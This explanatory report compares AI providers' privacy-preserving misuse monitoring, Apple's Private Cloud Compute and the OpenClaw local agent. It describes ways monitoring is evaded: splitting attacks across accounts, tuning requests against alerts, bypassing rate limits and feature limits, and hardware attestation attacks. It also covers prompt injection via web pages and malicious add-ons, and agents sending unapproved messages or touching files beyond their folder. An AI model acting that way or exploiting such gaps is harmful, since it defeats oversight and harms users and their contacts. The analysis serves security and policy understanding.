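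Pogorelec reports that once the data reaches the customer's storage, neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep copies, and their staff cannot review it. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon's Bedrock or Google's cloud, the cloud company runs the monitoring, and the data never leaves that company's systems. Customers pay for the storage, but Anthropic does not charge for EFS.

| | OpenAI's ZDR with Private Safety Processing | Anthropic's EFS |
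|---|---|---|
| Where content is stored | Customer's storage at Amazon or Microsoft | Customer's storage at Amazon or Google, with support for Claude on Microsoft's cloud to follow |
| Who holds the keys | Customer can hold a key needed to read the records | Customer, if it chooses that option |
| What the software reads | Each request on arrival, then stored records that a classifier or sampling rule selected | Each request on arrival, then a rolling window of traffic |
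| What signal leaves | Full alert to the customer; category and severity to OpenAI | Safety Case to the customer, without prompts or answers |
| Who reviews a flag | Customer; OpenAI decides on enforcement without seeing content | Customer |
| Main exceptions | Suspected child abuse images; customers whom OpenAI moves to another retention scheme | Customers who do not opt in to storage, keys or fully automated review |

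The last row matters because Anthropic's customers choose each of the three protections separately. A company could store its own data and still leave flagged conversations open to Anthropic's reviewers.

In September, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable with ordinary ZDR until EFS was ready. This is a little surprising, because in August it had called retention essential for detecting attacks spread across several requests. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the offer was for customers' own internal applications, filters still checked each request, and Anthropic could withdraw the offer if someone misused it. Given these limits, the company seems to have judged that a few months without the extra monitoring was an acceptable risk with customers it knew. That judgement is sensible, but it suggests that applying the same rule to every business was stricter than necessary.

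### Can software read data that the company cannot see?

Software has to decrypt text before searching it for an attack. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* pointed out in August that the companies' employees cannot read the conversations but their programs can, so the companies' claim is narrower than it may sound. The model also has to process each prompt to answer it, so the provider's service handles the customer's words even without monitoring.

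The restriction still protects customers. A curious employee cannot browse a bank's prompts, and a thief who breaks into the AI company does not find a month of them in one place. A customer with its own keys and storage can also cut off access to the records, though it would presumably lose access to the model as well.

Holding the key gives customers much less control over what the software does with text it has permission to read. A company could change the program to send back more detail, by choice or because a government ordered it to. Customers would need a way to confirm which program was running. Protected hardware like the kind Apple uses for its own cloud AI can help, because it can produce signed evidence of the software it is running, a technique called remote attestation.

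In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, discusses using such hardware for safety monitoring. He argues that these technical guarantees are stronger than a policy alone, and lists software updates, appeals and incidents among the remaining challenges. Updates are difficult because the company needs to change the monitor often as attackers change their methods, and each change gives customers a new program to trust.

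Anthropic has claimed that EFS gives customers the same "complete privacy" as ZDR. That is an exaggeration, because under ZDR no record is stored. *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* (Popular AI, 2026) made this objection before the official announcement, distinguishing where a compulsory copy is kept from whether it exists.

A copy in the customer's own storage can still leak, and a court can demand it. The preservation order in the New York copyright case did not cover customers with ZDR, but a law firm that now stores 30 days of prompts might have to search them if someone sues it. It is less clear whether a party suing OpenAI or Anthropic could obtain records in a customer's account, and neither company had addressed this by late August.

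The extra exposure may be small for a bank, which already stores far more sensitive records under strict rules. The exposure is larger for an organisation that chose ZDR so that no record would exist, such as a newspaper protecting its sources.

### When the customer is the attacker

Sending the flag to the customer works well when the customer is the victim. If a thief is using a hospital's account, or one of its employees is planning a break-in, the hospital's security staff want to know, and they are better placed than Anthropic to find out who is responsible. But Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that the customer must now provide the staff to review alerts, which a large bank can do more easily than a small clinic.

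The arrangement works badly when the people who receive the warnings are misusing the model. A company that broke into computers for paying clients could ignore every warning. It could also use the warnings to adjust its approach until they stopped.

OpenAI can partly address this problem because it receives the category and severity of each alert and can close an account without the customer's agreement. It can also impose Safety Retention and let its staff read flagged conversations. Deciding when to use these powers is difficult because a legitimate security firm testing its clients' defences might set off the same alerts as a criminal, and OpenAI cannot tell them apart by severity alone. It can ask for the records, but an honest firm might have promised its clients never to share them.

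Anthropic's answer is less complete. Its filters still check each request, and its usage policy still applies. But according to its announcement, EFS sends flags straight to the customer, and the announcement sets out no procedure for a customer that ignores a serious one. Help Net Security reports that nobody at Anthropic reads the flags. It would be sensible for EFS to also alert Anthropic when a severe case has stayed open too long, without sending it the conversation.

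Both companies reduce the problem by choosing which customers are eligible. A well-known bank is unlikely to turn to extortion, and an unknown company may fail to get approval. Approval protects less if the customer resells access. Anthropic allows certain products built on Claude to extend the temporary ZDR offer to their own business customers, and the firm that signed the agreement may then know little about the person using the model.

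### Patterns across customers

An attacker could also use stolen credentials to divide the work among accounts at different companies, so that no single customer's records would show the whole attack. For example, the attacker could use one account to look for a flaw, a second to write the exploit, and a third to ask how to hide the break-in.

Both companies give coordination across accounts as a reason for monitoring. "Accounts" could mean several accounts within one company or accounts at different companies, and neither explains in its announcement whether the new systems connect records from different customers. Connecting them is harder under these designs because each customer's conversations are in separate storage and may be under separate keys. OpenAI could notice that three customers had set off similar alerts in the same week, but the alerts' category and severity would seldom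 show that one person was behind them. With EFS, Amazon and Google each run the monitoring for their own cloud, so a pattern that spanned both clouds would be even harder to see.

A provider that held all the records could search them together. This was the main safety advantage of Anthropic's original 30-day rule over its replacement, at least for customers who bought directly from Anthropic. Even under the original rule, prompts sent through Amazon stayed with Amazon.

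The companies could recover some of this advantage by comparing limited descriptions of attacks, such as the address of a malicious server, without comparing conversations. They would have to decide how much detail to share, because a vague description would match many innocent customers and a precise one could reveal what a customer was working on. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst cited in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), observes that no system can detect behaviour over time without retaining some information. Detecting it across customers also requires combining the information retained from each.

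### Who checks the monitoring?

Gogia thinks the design is entirely feasible and that verifying it is the hard part. Verification would have to show that employees cannot read the conversations and that the software catches serious misuse without flagging too many innocent people.

Large customers can help check who can see their data, because they have their own security experts and records of access to their own storage. The banks that advised Anthropic asked who would hold the data and the keys, what automated review could see, and when a person might look. Large customers are less suited to checking whether monitoring catches misuse. A bank can judge the alerts it receives, but it doesn't know what the monitor missed and can't see other customers' activity.

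As of late August, neither company had published an independent audit of its design, or specific criteria for what counted as an attack. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as independent assessors of its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. A test of Private Safety Processing would fit that remit. The assessors could plant attacks, some in a single account and others spread across several customers, and publish the share that the system detected and its false alarm rate.

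### Who gets the new arrangement

OpenAI's zero data retention (ZDR) controls exclude consumers on its Free, Plus, Go and Pro plans, and Anthropic keeps conversations from all its consumer plans. Someone who asks ChatGPT about an illness therefore has less privacy from OpenAI than a hospital that sends the same question through an approved business account. OpenAI also needs records it can open to search for threats of violence.

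Monitoring helps bystanders if it stops an attack on a company that holds their data, but it helps them much less when the customer itself is the threat. If an employer used a model to work out which of its staff were pregnant or planning to strike, the software might miss the misuse because it might look nothing like a cyberattack, and if the software did flag it, the alert would go to the employer.

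Open-weight models have no such monitoring when people run them on their own machines. A careful attacker can use GLM-5.3 without leaving a record with anyone, so the new monitoring systems work best against people who want abilities that only closed models have. Each of those abilities stays exclusive to closed models for only a few months.

Stronger models sharpened the conflict between safety and privacy in June, when Anthropic decided that it could no longer offer them safely without keeping records. By November the new design had eased the conflict for large customers, who gave up some of ZDR's privacy but got most of it back in the form of control over the records. Technology was only part of the reason. Customer-held keys and cloud storage already existed, and Gogia notes that security companies have worked from derived signals for a generation. The new factor was that banks and other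 large buyers refused to accept the first arrangement while a competitor was offering them another. Individual ChatGPT or Claude users have far less bargaining power, although similar technology could let them keep encrypted records in their own cloud accounts. The company would then find flags harder to handle, since a person using the model alone has no security department to receive them.

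## Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC), introduced in 2024, handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac. It offers individual customers a kind of privacy that banks had to negotiate for. Apple controls the service but is not supposed to be able to read what passes through it, and nobody, including the customer, stores the conversations.

PCC relies on the protected hardware of confidential computing to keep Apple from reading users' requests. A messaging app can encrypt a message so that only the recipient can open it, but a model needs the actual words of a request to answer it. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains that the server therefore has to decrypt the request, and that the rest of the design tries to stop anyone from reading it there.

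### One request, step by step

When someone asks an iPhone to summarise an email from their doctor, the phone first decides whether its own model can do the job. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) examined the software on Apple devices and found that proofreading and rewriting stayed on the device, while summarising an email used remote servers. The devices did not tell users where a request was processed and had no setting to keep everything local. According to *Apple adds new popup for AI features* (Christoffel, 2026), Apple added a notice in July 2026 for features that send data to Google's cloud.

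The phone must then prove, without revealing whose it is, that it may use the service. Apple checks that the device is genuine and signs a digital pass for it using a blind signature, which lets Apple sign the pass without seeing it. In simplified form, the phone chooses a pass *m* and a random number *r*, and sends Apple *m* × *r*^*e*, where *e* is part of Apple's public key. Apple signs by raising this to a secret power *d*. Because *d* reverses the effect of *e*, the result is *m*^*d* × *r*. The phone divides by *r* to get *m*^*d*, which is a valid signature on the pass. (The arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large public number.) The phone exchanges this pass for a batch of single-use passes and uses one for each request.

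The phone next checks the server's software, a step called attestation. The server's hardware computes a short fingerprint of the code it is running and signs it with a key that should never leave the chip. The phone compares the fingerprint with a public log of software versions, from which Apple cannot remove an entry without detection. The phone sends the request only if the fingerprint matches an entry in the log, and encrypts it so that only a small group of servers it has checked can open it.

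The encrypted request travels through another company's relay, which cannot read the email and hides the phone's internet address from the PCC server. The server reads the email, writes the summary, sends it back and then deletes both the email and the summary. Apple's engineers cannot log in to the server remotely, and apart from replies, only approved measurements can leave it. Each restart also destroys the keys to the server's disk, so nobody can read anything left there by mistake. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) adds that the promise to keep nothing can hold only if Apple doesn't use the system for training, since a trained model retains some information from its training data.

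Hiding the sender also makes it hard to attack a particular person. Suppose an attacker secretly controls 10 of 10,000 servers and each request goes to a server chosen at random. Each request then has a 0.1% chance of reaching a compromised server. Over 1,000 requests, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Heavy users are therefore likely to have a request exposed eventually, but the attacker cannot choose whose it will be. The attacker also may not know who sent it, although the text itself might still identify someone, as when the doctor's email names the patient.

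### From Apple's servers to Google's

Until June 2026, PCC ran only on Apple's chips in Apple's own server fleet. Apple had agreed in January to base its next models on Google's Gemini, according to the companies' joint statement (Google, 2026). *Apple Asks Google to Run Siri on Its Servers* (MacRumors, 2026) reports that Apple's servers were a poor fit for such large models because they used chips from consumer devices and took longer than others to update.

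On 8 June Apple extended PCC to Google's cloud. According to The Next Web, simple tasks stay on the device, harder ones go to Apple's servers, and the rebuilt Siri uses a model with 1.2 trillion weights on Nvidia chips at Google. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says the Google machines also use Intel processors and a Google security chip. Apple still decides which software its phones will trust. It planned to phase in the protections over the summer, so early users of the preview did not have all of them.

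The service is also spreading beyond Apple's own features. Scott (2026) reports in *Hedy AI Brings Apple (NASDAQ* that the meeting assistant Hedy AI began offering PCC as an option with September's iOS 27. Developers can use PCC free if they meet certain conditions, including having fewer than two million downloads, according to AIUU (2026) in *Private Cloud Computeとは*.

### What users still have to trust

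Attestation works only if the key in the chip stays secret, because anyone who copies the key can make an unprotected computer look like a protected one. Users must therefore trust the chip maker. For the original servers, Apple designs the chip, writes the software, issues the certificates and makes the phone that checks them. Someone who thinks Apple is dishonest therefore gets less reassurance from attestation than someone who fears a careless employee or a thief.

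The public log limits what Apple could do in secret. To start recording requests, Apple would have to list the altered software in the log, fake a server's evidence or change the check on people's phones. A court that wanted old conversations, as in the New York case against OpenAI, would find none, and an order to start keeping them would probably require new software that outsiders could inspect. They might not be able to inspect it immediately, because Apple allows itself up to 90 days after logging a version to publish the software.

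Publication also doesn't guarantee that outsiders will understand the code. Apple releases the finished programs but only part of the human-readable source. Dittmar and colleagues note that researchers cannot build the programs from source and check that the result matches Apple's. They have to work backwards from the finished programs, which takes longer and makes it easier to miss something.

Software can pass attestation and still have a dangerous flaw, because attestation shows only which software is running. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a flaw in the program that starts a PCC server. An attacker who could supply the server's start-up settings could write files with full privileges and redirect some of its internal measurements to an outside machine. One of the checks that might have stopped this was an empty function in the published code. The researcher found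 the flaw in a simulated server that Apple provides for research, and received $150,000. This is good evidence for publishing the software, but it also shows that a flaw can remain in published code for some time.

To secure the servers physically, Apple takes high-resolution images of each server's parts before sealing it, fits a switch that detects tampering, and repeats the checks at the data centre with an outside observer present. Apple has also commissioned an independent audit of how it certifies the servers. However, its description of the audited system leaves out the work of three outside data-centre companies that Apple relies on for some of the physical security.

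### Breaking protected hardware for under $1,000

In October 2025, *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, showed how much depends on keeping people away from the machines. The attack uses a device that sits between a server's processor and its memory and monitors the data passing between them. An earlier estimate put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but the researchers built theirs for under $1,000 with second-hand parts, tweezers and a soldering iron.

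The data was encrypted, but the same value in the same place always produced the same encrypted result, so the researchers could recognise repeated values without decrypting them. They worked out an Intel processor's secret key by watching it sign a piece of evidence. They could then sign false evidence for a computer with no protection.

The attack also extracted keys from AMD's protected machines. The researchers got around Nvidia's protection less directly, by presenting evidence from an Nvidia chip in a different computer as if it came from their own. This let them pass Nvidia's check while running AI software with no protection.

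An attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system. That rules out most criminals but not a dishonest data-centre operator, whom many customers buy confidential computing to guard against. The attack appeared weeks after two others on protected hardware, according to The Hacker News (2025).

AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no fix because its protection was never meant to stop physical attacks. SC Media reports that Intel doesn't plan one either. Chuang and colleagues write that, according to Intel, a microcode update cannot change the memory encryption in current processors, and they expect this kind of attack to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

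SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes a newer attack that needs no probe. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden studied a common way of combining attestation with a secure internet connection. In the attack, the user's device checks a genuine server, but an attacker diverts the connection to a compromised machine. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection, and none prevented the diversion. The flaw affects Meta's private AI service for WhatsApp. It may not affect PCC, because Apple's phones encrypt each request to a key belonging to the server they have checked, instead of relying on the connection alone.

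TEE.fail did not test Apple's chips, so it does not show whether the original PCC servers are vulnerable. Apple mounts memory in the same package as the processor, which should make a probe harder to fit. Apple also assumes that a skilled attacker might get into a server, so it designed PCC to prevent that attacker from choosing which user to target.

The attack is relevant to the newer part of PCC, which uses Intel and Nvidia hardware. Apple announced that part just over seven months after the attack became public and says the system doesn't rely on confidential computing alone. Apple keeps a tamper-evident list of every Google machine in the system, and for parts that could leak user data it requires evidence traceable to at least two independent vendors. A stolen Intel key should therefore not be enough to add a fake server. InfoQ (2026) sees these measures as a sign of how deeply Apple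 distrusts the infrastructure it rents. The measures offer less protection against someone who tampers with a machine already on the list, so Apple's users now depend on Google's physical security as well as Apple's.

### Other private services, and computing on encrypted data

Google's Private AI Compute, announced in November 2025, resembles the original PCC. Google runs Gemini models on chips of its own design, and the user's device checks the servers before sending anything. Meta's Private Processing applies AI to WhatsApp messages at the user's request, for instance to summarise a long group chat, without letting Meta read them. It uses AMD and Nvidia hardware, so the 2025 attack matters more for Meta than for Google's AI chips, which the researchers did not test.

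Confidential computing slows processing only slightly. When Zhu and colleagues tested Nvidia's H100 chip in 2024, most typical requests to a language model slowed by less than 7%, and large models hardly slowed at all. Most of the delay came from moving encrypted data in and out of the chip. The test covered only the chip, and Apple's, Google's and Meta's services also use relays and extra checks that add their own delays.

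Homomorphic encryption would remove the need to trust the hardware with the data, because the server would compute on the request without ever decrypting it. Some encryption schemes have the property that multiplying two encrypted numbers gives the encrypted form of their sum:

*E*(*a*) × *E*(*b*) = *E*(*a* + *b*).

A server can then add *a* and *b* without learning either. Fully homomorphic schemes support both addition and multiplication, which is enough in principle to run a language model, but each operation takes far more computation, and some steps in a model are hard to express as sums and products. Apple uses the technique for narrow tasks, such as looking up an unknown caller's number, but not for its large models.

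A related method splits the data among several servers that compute together, so that no single server has all of it. In 2023 Dong and colleagues reported that their system, PUMA, needed about five minutes per token to run a model with seven billion weights. A normal server producing 30 tokens a second would be about 9,000 times faster. Researchers have improved these methods since, but Siri's new model has over 170 times as many weights. Protected hardware is therefore likely to remain the practical choice for large models for some time.

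### Preventing misuse without reading requests

If someone used PCC to plan a shooting, Apple would have no conversation to review and no account history to give the police. It would not even have the records that business customers now keep on behalf of OpenAI and Anthropic. Apple can still try to prevent misuse in three main ways, none of which requires a person to read anything.

Apple can put a filter inside the protected machine. The filter checks each request, blocks it if it is dangerous, and keeps no record of it. Dittmar and colleagues found that Apple's filters are similar to those of other AI services. But without a record of past requests, a filter cannot detect an attack spread across several innocent-looking ones. Apple also has trouble learning from the filter's mistakes, because nobody sees the harmful requests it let through or the innocent ones it blocked. Publishing the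 filter also makes misuse harder to stop, because an attacker could study it on their own computer before trying anything on the real service.

The server could block a device after repeated violations, without identifying its user, by using the longer-lived pass in each encrypted request. Apple's documentation describes this as a possible future measure. Dittmar and colleagues found that the servers did not yet check the pass's signature, although the published code included such a check. Using the pass this way would reduce privacy somewhat, because the server would have to be able to link requests from the same device.

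Another option is to limit what the model can do. PCC began with narrow features such as summaries, which are harder to misuse than a chat window. But these limits can be bypassed. Dittmar and colleagues turned off security protections on a Mac, got past the built-in features, and made a working chatbot from Apple's model. Limits in the model itself are harder to bypass, since no change to the Mac can give the model knowledge it never had, but they also make it less useful to honest people.

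Finally, Apple limits how many requests each device can make. The single-use passes let it do this without knowing who owns the device. Dittmar and colleagues could make roughly 1,000 requests a day with one longer-lived pass before reaching a hard limit, and as few as 400 consecutive requests in a day sometimes triggered a block lasting a month or two. They also obtained six longer-lived passes from a single device and reused some "single-use" passes up to five times. In response, Apple clarified its documentation but did not change the system.

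Anonymous passes can also be stolen. *Too Private to Tell* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) showed that malicious software on a victim's Mac could copy the passes for use on another computer if the victim approved a confusing security prompt. The thief's requests then counted against the victim's allowance. The victim couldn't cancel the passes, and Apple had no way to trace the thief. Apple made the passes harder to reach in macOS 26.2. The researchers consider this only a partial fix, and Apple was working on another.

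Even a perfect rate limit controls only the quantity of misuse. An attacker could try 300 versions of a forbidden request and stay well within a limit of 1,000 a day, and some harmful questions only need to be asked once. Rate limits work better against people who want to resell the service or send spam, because those people need to make many requests.

### A modest assistant and a frontier model

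These weaknesses matter little when the assistant can't do much harm. The model that Dittmar and colleagues tested in early 2026 scored well below the leading models, particularly on harder questions. A criminal who used it to summarise stolen emails would save some time, but he could do the same with a model on his own laptop, where nobody would see him either. Reading everyone's requests to catch him would take away the privacy of hundreds of millions of people and add very little safety.

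Keeping no records is riskier with a model like GPT-6.2 Astra, which can break into AISI's hardest test network. An anonymous user could spend days on such an attack while the servers deleted each request after answering it. Investigators would have no record of what the model had done, and the company might not learn that its filters had failed until a victim reported a break-in. Staff who read suspicious conversations can also discover attack methods that nobody thought to build a filter for. Simulated attacks by a company's own testers can replace some of that knowledge, but only for methods the testers think of.

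Siri is still far from that level in hacking, as far as public tests show, but it is becoming more capable. Apple says the version on Google's cloud handles complex reasoning and uses tools, so it can act as well as write. Third-party apps also give people more ways to direct the model than Apple's original buttons did.

A company could monitor the use of each new frontier model at first, then move the model to servers where nobody else can read a user's requests once open-weight models have caught up. By then, someone who wanted to misuse the model in secret could download an equivalent, so the private service would add less danger. For hacking, the wait would be about four to seven months if open models keep catching up at the recent pace. The wait should be longer if the private service would make a dangerous ability much cheaper or easier to use than the open model does, and it would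 have no end date for a biological capability that every developer had agreed to withhold.

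## OpenClaw: an AI agent on the user's own machine

Apple's customers must still trust remote servers. Running the AI on their own computer seems simpler, and in early 2026 many people tried it with OpenClaw. OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the first version in November 2025, and the project has had its present name since 30 January 2026. Two weeks after the name change, Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI, and a non-profit foundation now runs the project.

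The owner gives the agent orders through a chat app such as WhatsApp or Telegram. OpenClaw lists everyday uses such as summarising the inbox and calendar, drafting emails, sending reminders and filling in web forms. These tasks require a lot of access. Fort wrote in February, in *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures*, that people were connecting it to their email, calendars, social media and messaging apps, and developers were giving it the digital keys to their infrastructure. By default, the agent can run commands on the computer without asking for approval, which OpenClaw's *Security* describes as a deliberate choice made for convenience.

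### What leaves the machine

The agent's settings, working files and memory of past conversations stay on the computer that runs it, but the model often runs elsewhere. According to OpenClaw's *Where things live on disk*, messages to a model provider such as Anthropic or OpenAI go to that company's servers, and chat apps store messages on theirs. An agent with a remote model may therefore send the provider far more than its owner types, such as the full text of a tax return it is summarising.

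Some promoters of local AI overlook this. Apidog, a software vendor, lists OpenClaw conversations as "Private (local only)" and says there is no external data to subpoena. That can be true only if the model also runs locally, and even then the company behind the chat app may have a copy of the conversation.

There seems to be no public count of how many OpenClaw users rely on remote models. The foundation could not supply one, because the daily update check it receives leaves out the model's name. Most users probably rely on remote models, since good local ones need expensive hardware. OpenClaw's *Local models* also advises people with a local model to keep a hosted one configured as a fallback. Anyone who follows that advice may send private data to a provider when the local model crashes.

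The agent may not run on the user's own machine either. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) quotes a user who put OpenClaw on a rented Amazon server "to avoid it having access to my files". That user trusted a cloud company more than the agent, which was reasonable given how the agent worked.

### Three set-ups

The privacy of local AI depends on where the model runs and whether it can use tools, such as a web browser, an email account or the computer's files.

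| Set-up | What the model provider can learn | What a thief can get | What the user's contacts can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local agent, remote model | Prompts, and any emails, files or command results that the agent passes on | History, files, passwords and control of connected accounts from the computer; any stored prompts from the provider | Privacy of their messages, from both the provider and a thief; they may also receive messages the user never approved |
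| Local agent, local model | Nothing, unless a hosted fallback takes over | History, files, passwords and control of connected accounts | Privacy of their messages if a thief gets in or the agent leaks them; they may also receive messages the user never approved |
| Local model, no tools | Nothing | Saved chats, and whatever else the thief finds on the computer | Privacy of whatever the user typed about them |

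If the model runs on the user's own computer, no model provider receives the user's data, but a thief who breaks into the computer gets just as much as before. Removing the agent's tools does more to protect the user's contacts, who never agreed to let an agent read their messages. Without tools, the model can't message anyone, though it can still give the user bad advice. By default, an agent with messaging access can send messages across different conversations and services, according to OpenClaw's documentation. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026), an analysis of reported security problems, quotes a user who connected the agent to Discord and Telegram and then found it sending messages on Discord and Instagram without permission.

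### What ordinary hardware can run

A model runs at a reasonable speed only if its weights fit in memory. At two bytes per weight, a model with 27 billion weights needs 54 gigabytes (GB). Quantisation can compress each weight to half a byte, which cuts this to 13.5 GB. The model then fits on a 24 GB graphics card, with room for the text the agent is working on.

NVIDIA's *Install a local-first AI agent* recommends Qwen3.6 27B (27 billion weights) for OpenClaw on cards with at least 24 GB. It suggests Qwen 3.5 9B or Gemma 4 12B for cards with 12 to 16 GB, and Qwen 3.5 4B for cards with 6 to 8 GB. NVIDIA sells the cards, but OpenClaw itself recommends at least two top-specification Mac Studio computers or equivalent hardware, costing about $30,000, for an agent that runs comfortably. It says a single 24 GB card can handle only lighter requests, and slowly.

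Hardware Corner's *OpenClaw (local)* estimates that a local model needs about 190 billion weights or more to come close to cloud models in ability. Even at half a byte each, 190 billion weights take up 95 GB. Smaller models are less reliable on long tasks, where the agent has to keep track of its plan and recover from errors. If a local model struggles, OpenClaw suggests removing the browser, scheduling and messaging tools, and as a last resort all tools. Without tools, the agent is a private chatbot, which is useful but can't do tasks such as sorting the inbox.

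Smaller models are also easier to trick into following a stranger's instructions, and heavy compression makes this worse. OpenClaw's documentation warns against using weak models for agents that have tools or read untrusted material. NVIDIA suggests a 4-billion-weight model for the smallest graphics cards, which is hard to reconcile with that warning. Local models also lack the filters that a provider runs on its servers. So on ordinary hardware, an agent that keeps all its data from the provider may be more likely to leak it to someone else. This risk should fall as models that run at home catch up with today's best, but attackers will have better models too.

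### The failures of early 2026

OpenClaw's control panel should normally be reachable only from the computer that runs it, but many owners opened it to the internet. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild*, by the security researcher Silas Cutler, found 21,639 exposed installations on 31 January, up from about 1,000 less than a week earlier. Most still required a token, which works like a password. MITRE (2026), an American research organisation, describes a case without such protection, in which a researcher who found hundreds of exposed control panels was able to read the passwords for connected services and give the agents commands.

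In February the security company SecurityScorecard counted 40,214 exposed OpenClaw installations and judged that attackers could take over 12,812 of them remotely, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. The company linked 549 installations to earlier breaches, and its count of exposed installations later reached 135,000. CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) reports that a Censys search on 31 March found 63,070, while *ASTELD* (2026) gives about 500,000 for the same month. Both March figures came from Censys searches, so the two searches must have counted different things. The lower figure is safer to use because it includes only installations that had answered a very recent scan.

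About half of those 63,070 were on the servers of three Chinese cloud companies. Home routers usually block unexpected connections, so these counts reflect OpenClaw use on rented servers better than use on laptops at home.

The worst early flaw, however, also put laptops at risk. Researchers at DepthFirst discovered it in late January, according to the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* (2026). MITRE reports that clicking one malicious link could give an attacker control of the agent and then of the whole computer. The project released a fix on 29 January, but SecurityScorecard found that 78% of exposed installations were still running older versions, according to HEAL Security. In April the firm Cyera disclosed another four serious flaws, one with a severity score of 9.6 out of 10. The project has since fixed all four, according to ClawSpiral's *Four Critical OpenClaw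 Vulnerabilities Patched, 245,000 Servers Were Exposed* (2026).

Criminals also published harmful add-ons (OpenClaw calls add-ons "skills"). An add-on can use all the agent's permissions, so a malicious one doesn't need to break into anything. Koi (2026), a security company, found that 341 of the 2,857 add-ons in ClawHub, the project's marketplace, were malicious (12%). By 16 February it had found 824 malicious add-ons, including fake security scanners, among more than 10,700 (under 8%). Bitdefender put the early share higher, at about 17% of the add-ons it analysed, according to Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks.

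Prompt injection works because a language model receives its owner's orders and the contents of web pages and emails in the same form, as text. The model may mistake an instruction hidden in a page or email for an order from its owner. In a demonstration that MITRE dates to 3 February, researchers at HiddenLayer used a web page to make OpenClaw run a program its owner had not approved. The program left lasting instructions that let the attacker keep directing the agent.

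Problems with access, such as weak logins and excessive permissions, were simpler than injection and more common. They make up 35.3% of the weaknesses identified in *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* compared with 16.7% for injection. These are shares of reported weaknesses, so they don't show which kind did the most damage.

Trend Micro, another security company, argues that such risks affect all AI agents and that OpenClaw only amplifies them. This is true of prompt injection and malicious add-ons, which threaten any agent with tools, even one hosted by a large company. Exposed control panels and missing updates have more to do with local control, because each owner has to configure and update their own copy. The Chinese government responded to the risks on 11 March by restricting state-run companies and government agencies from installing OpenClaw on office devices, CyberDesserts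 reports.

### Repairs, and what they left alone

Steinberger writes on the OpenClaw blog that the project received 1,309 security reports between 10 January and 30 April. It published 535 and closed 746 as invalid. Of the 109 reports labelled critical, it published only 14. He complains that many people reported the agent for doing its job, such as running commands.

Steinberger also objects to *Agents of Chaos*, a paper in which 20 researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks and caused some alarming failures. The researchers had disabled guardrails, given the agents broad access and used no sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits what a program can touch. He says users don't get this setup when they install OpenClaw. He has a point about the guardrails, but according to the project's documentation, the sandbox is off by default.

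The marketplace has improved more clearly. In February the project began checking every add-on with VirusTotal, Google's malware-scanning service, according to The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026). By June each new version went through three scanners before publication, and another system used their findings to rate it clean, suspicious or malicious, IT Brief UK reports. Steinberger writes that in one month the team also handled about 460 appeals from developers whose add-ons had been wrongly flagged.

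In September the project published the results of an audit by the security firm Trail of Bits. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reports that the audit confirmed 24 flaws, two of them high-severity and none critical, and that the project fixed all those it could act on. That is a good result for software that was in such trouble in February, but the agent is still powerful by default. ClawBeat's *I Tested OpenClaw’s Security Boundaries* (2026) summarises an October test in which a blogger ran a recent version with a local model of 4 billion weights. The agent could read, change and delete files outside its assigned folder. The software was working as designed, since OpenClaw's documentation says that the agent starts in that folder but is confined to it only if the user turns on the sandbox.

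### Nobody is in charge of every copy

The OpenClaw Foundation can publish a fix but cannot make anyone install it. Claw Times, retelling an interview with Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks, notes that OpenClaw has no central kill switch and no way to update every copy at once.

The foundation also receives no prompts or messages, which is good for privacy but means it cannot notice the same malicious email reaching a thousand agents. An outside organization that monitors attacks, SANS Internet Storm Center, ran a decoy server that recorded 52 searches for AI tools, including OpenClaw, between 10 March and 13 April. But a decoy detects people looking for targets and misses instructions hidden in someone's inbox.

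A remote model's provider is better placed to spot such an instruction, because it may receive the same text from many customers' agents and can add a filter that protects them all. Running a model locally keeps the provider from seeing the user's requests, but the user also loses any warnings the provider might have given. A private cloud service like Apple's is a compromise because its operator can update every server without reading the requests.

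### Many small breaches or one large one

Advocates of local AI can reply that many small breaches, each exposing one household, are better than one large one.

Suppose *N* people use AI, and a provider that stores all their conversations has a yearly chance *q* of a breach that exposes everyone. The expected number of people exposed each year is *qN*. If each person instead stores their conversations on their own machine, with a yearly chance *p* of a break-in, the expected number is *pN*. Local storage therefore lowers the expected number only if *p* is smaller than *q*, meaning the average user is less likely to be breached than the provider. Few users have a security team, but a provider is a much more attractive target.

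The advocates' case is stronger for the worst year. The table uses invented rates for a million users because nobody has good figures for the real rates.

| Arrangement | Average number exposed per year | Number exposed in the worst year of a hundred |
|---|---|---|
| One provider with a 1% chance of a total breach | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Local agents and models, each with a separate 2% chance of a break-in | 20,000 | About 20,300 |
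| The same, plus a 1% chance of a shared flaw that exposes 30% of users | About 23,000 | About 314,000 |
| Local agents with separate 2% risks, all using the provider's model | About 30,000 | 1,000,000 |

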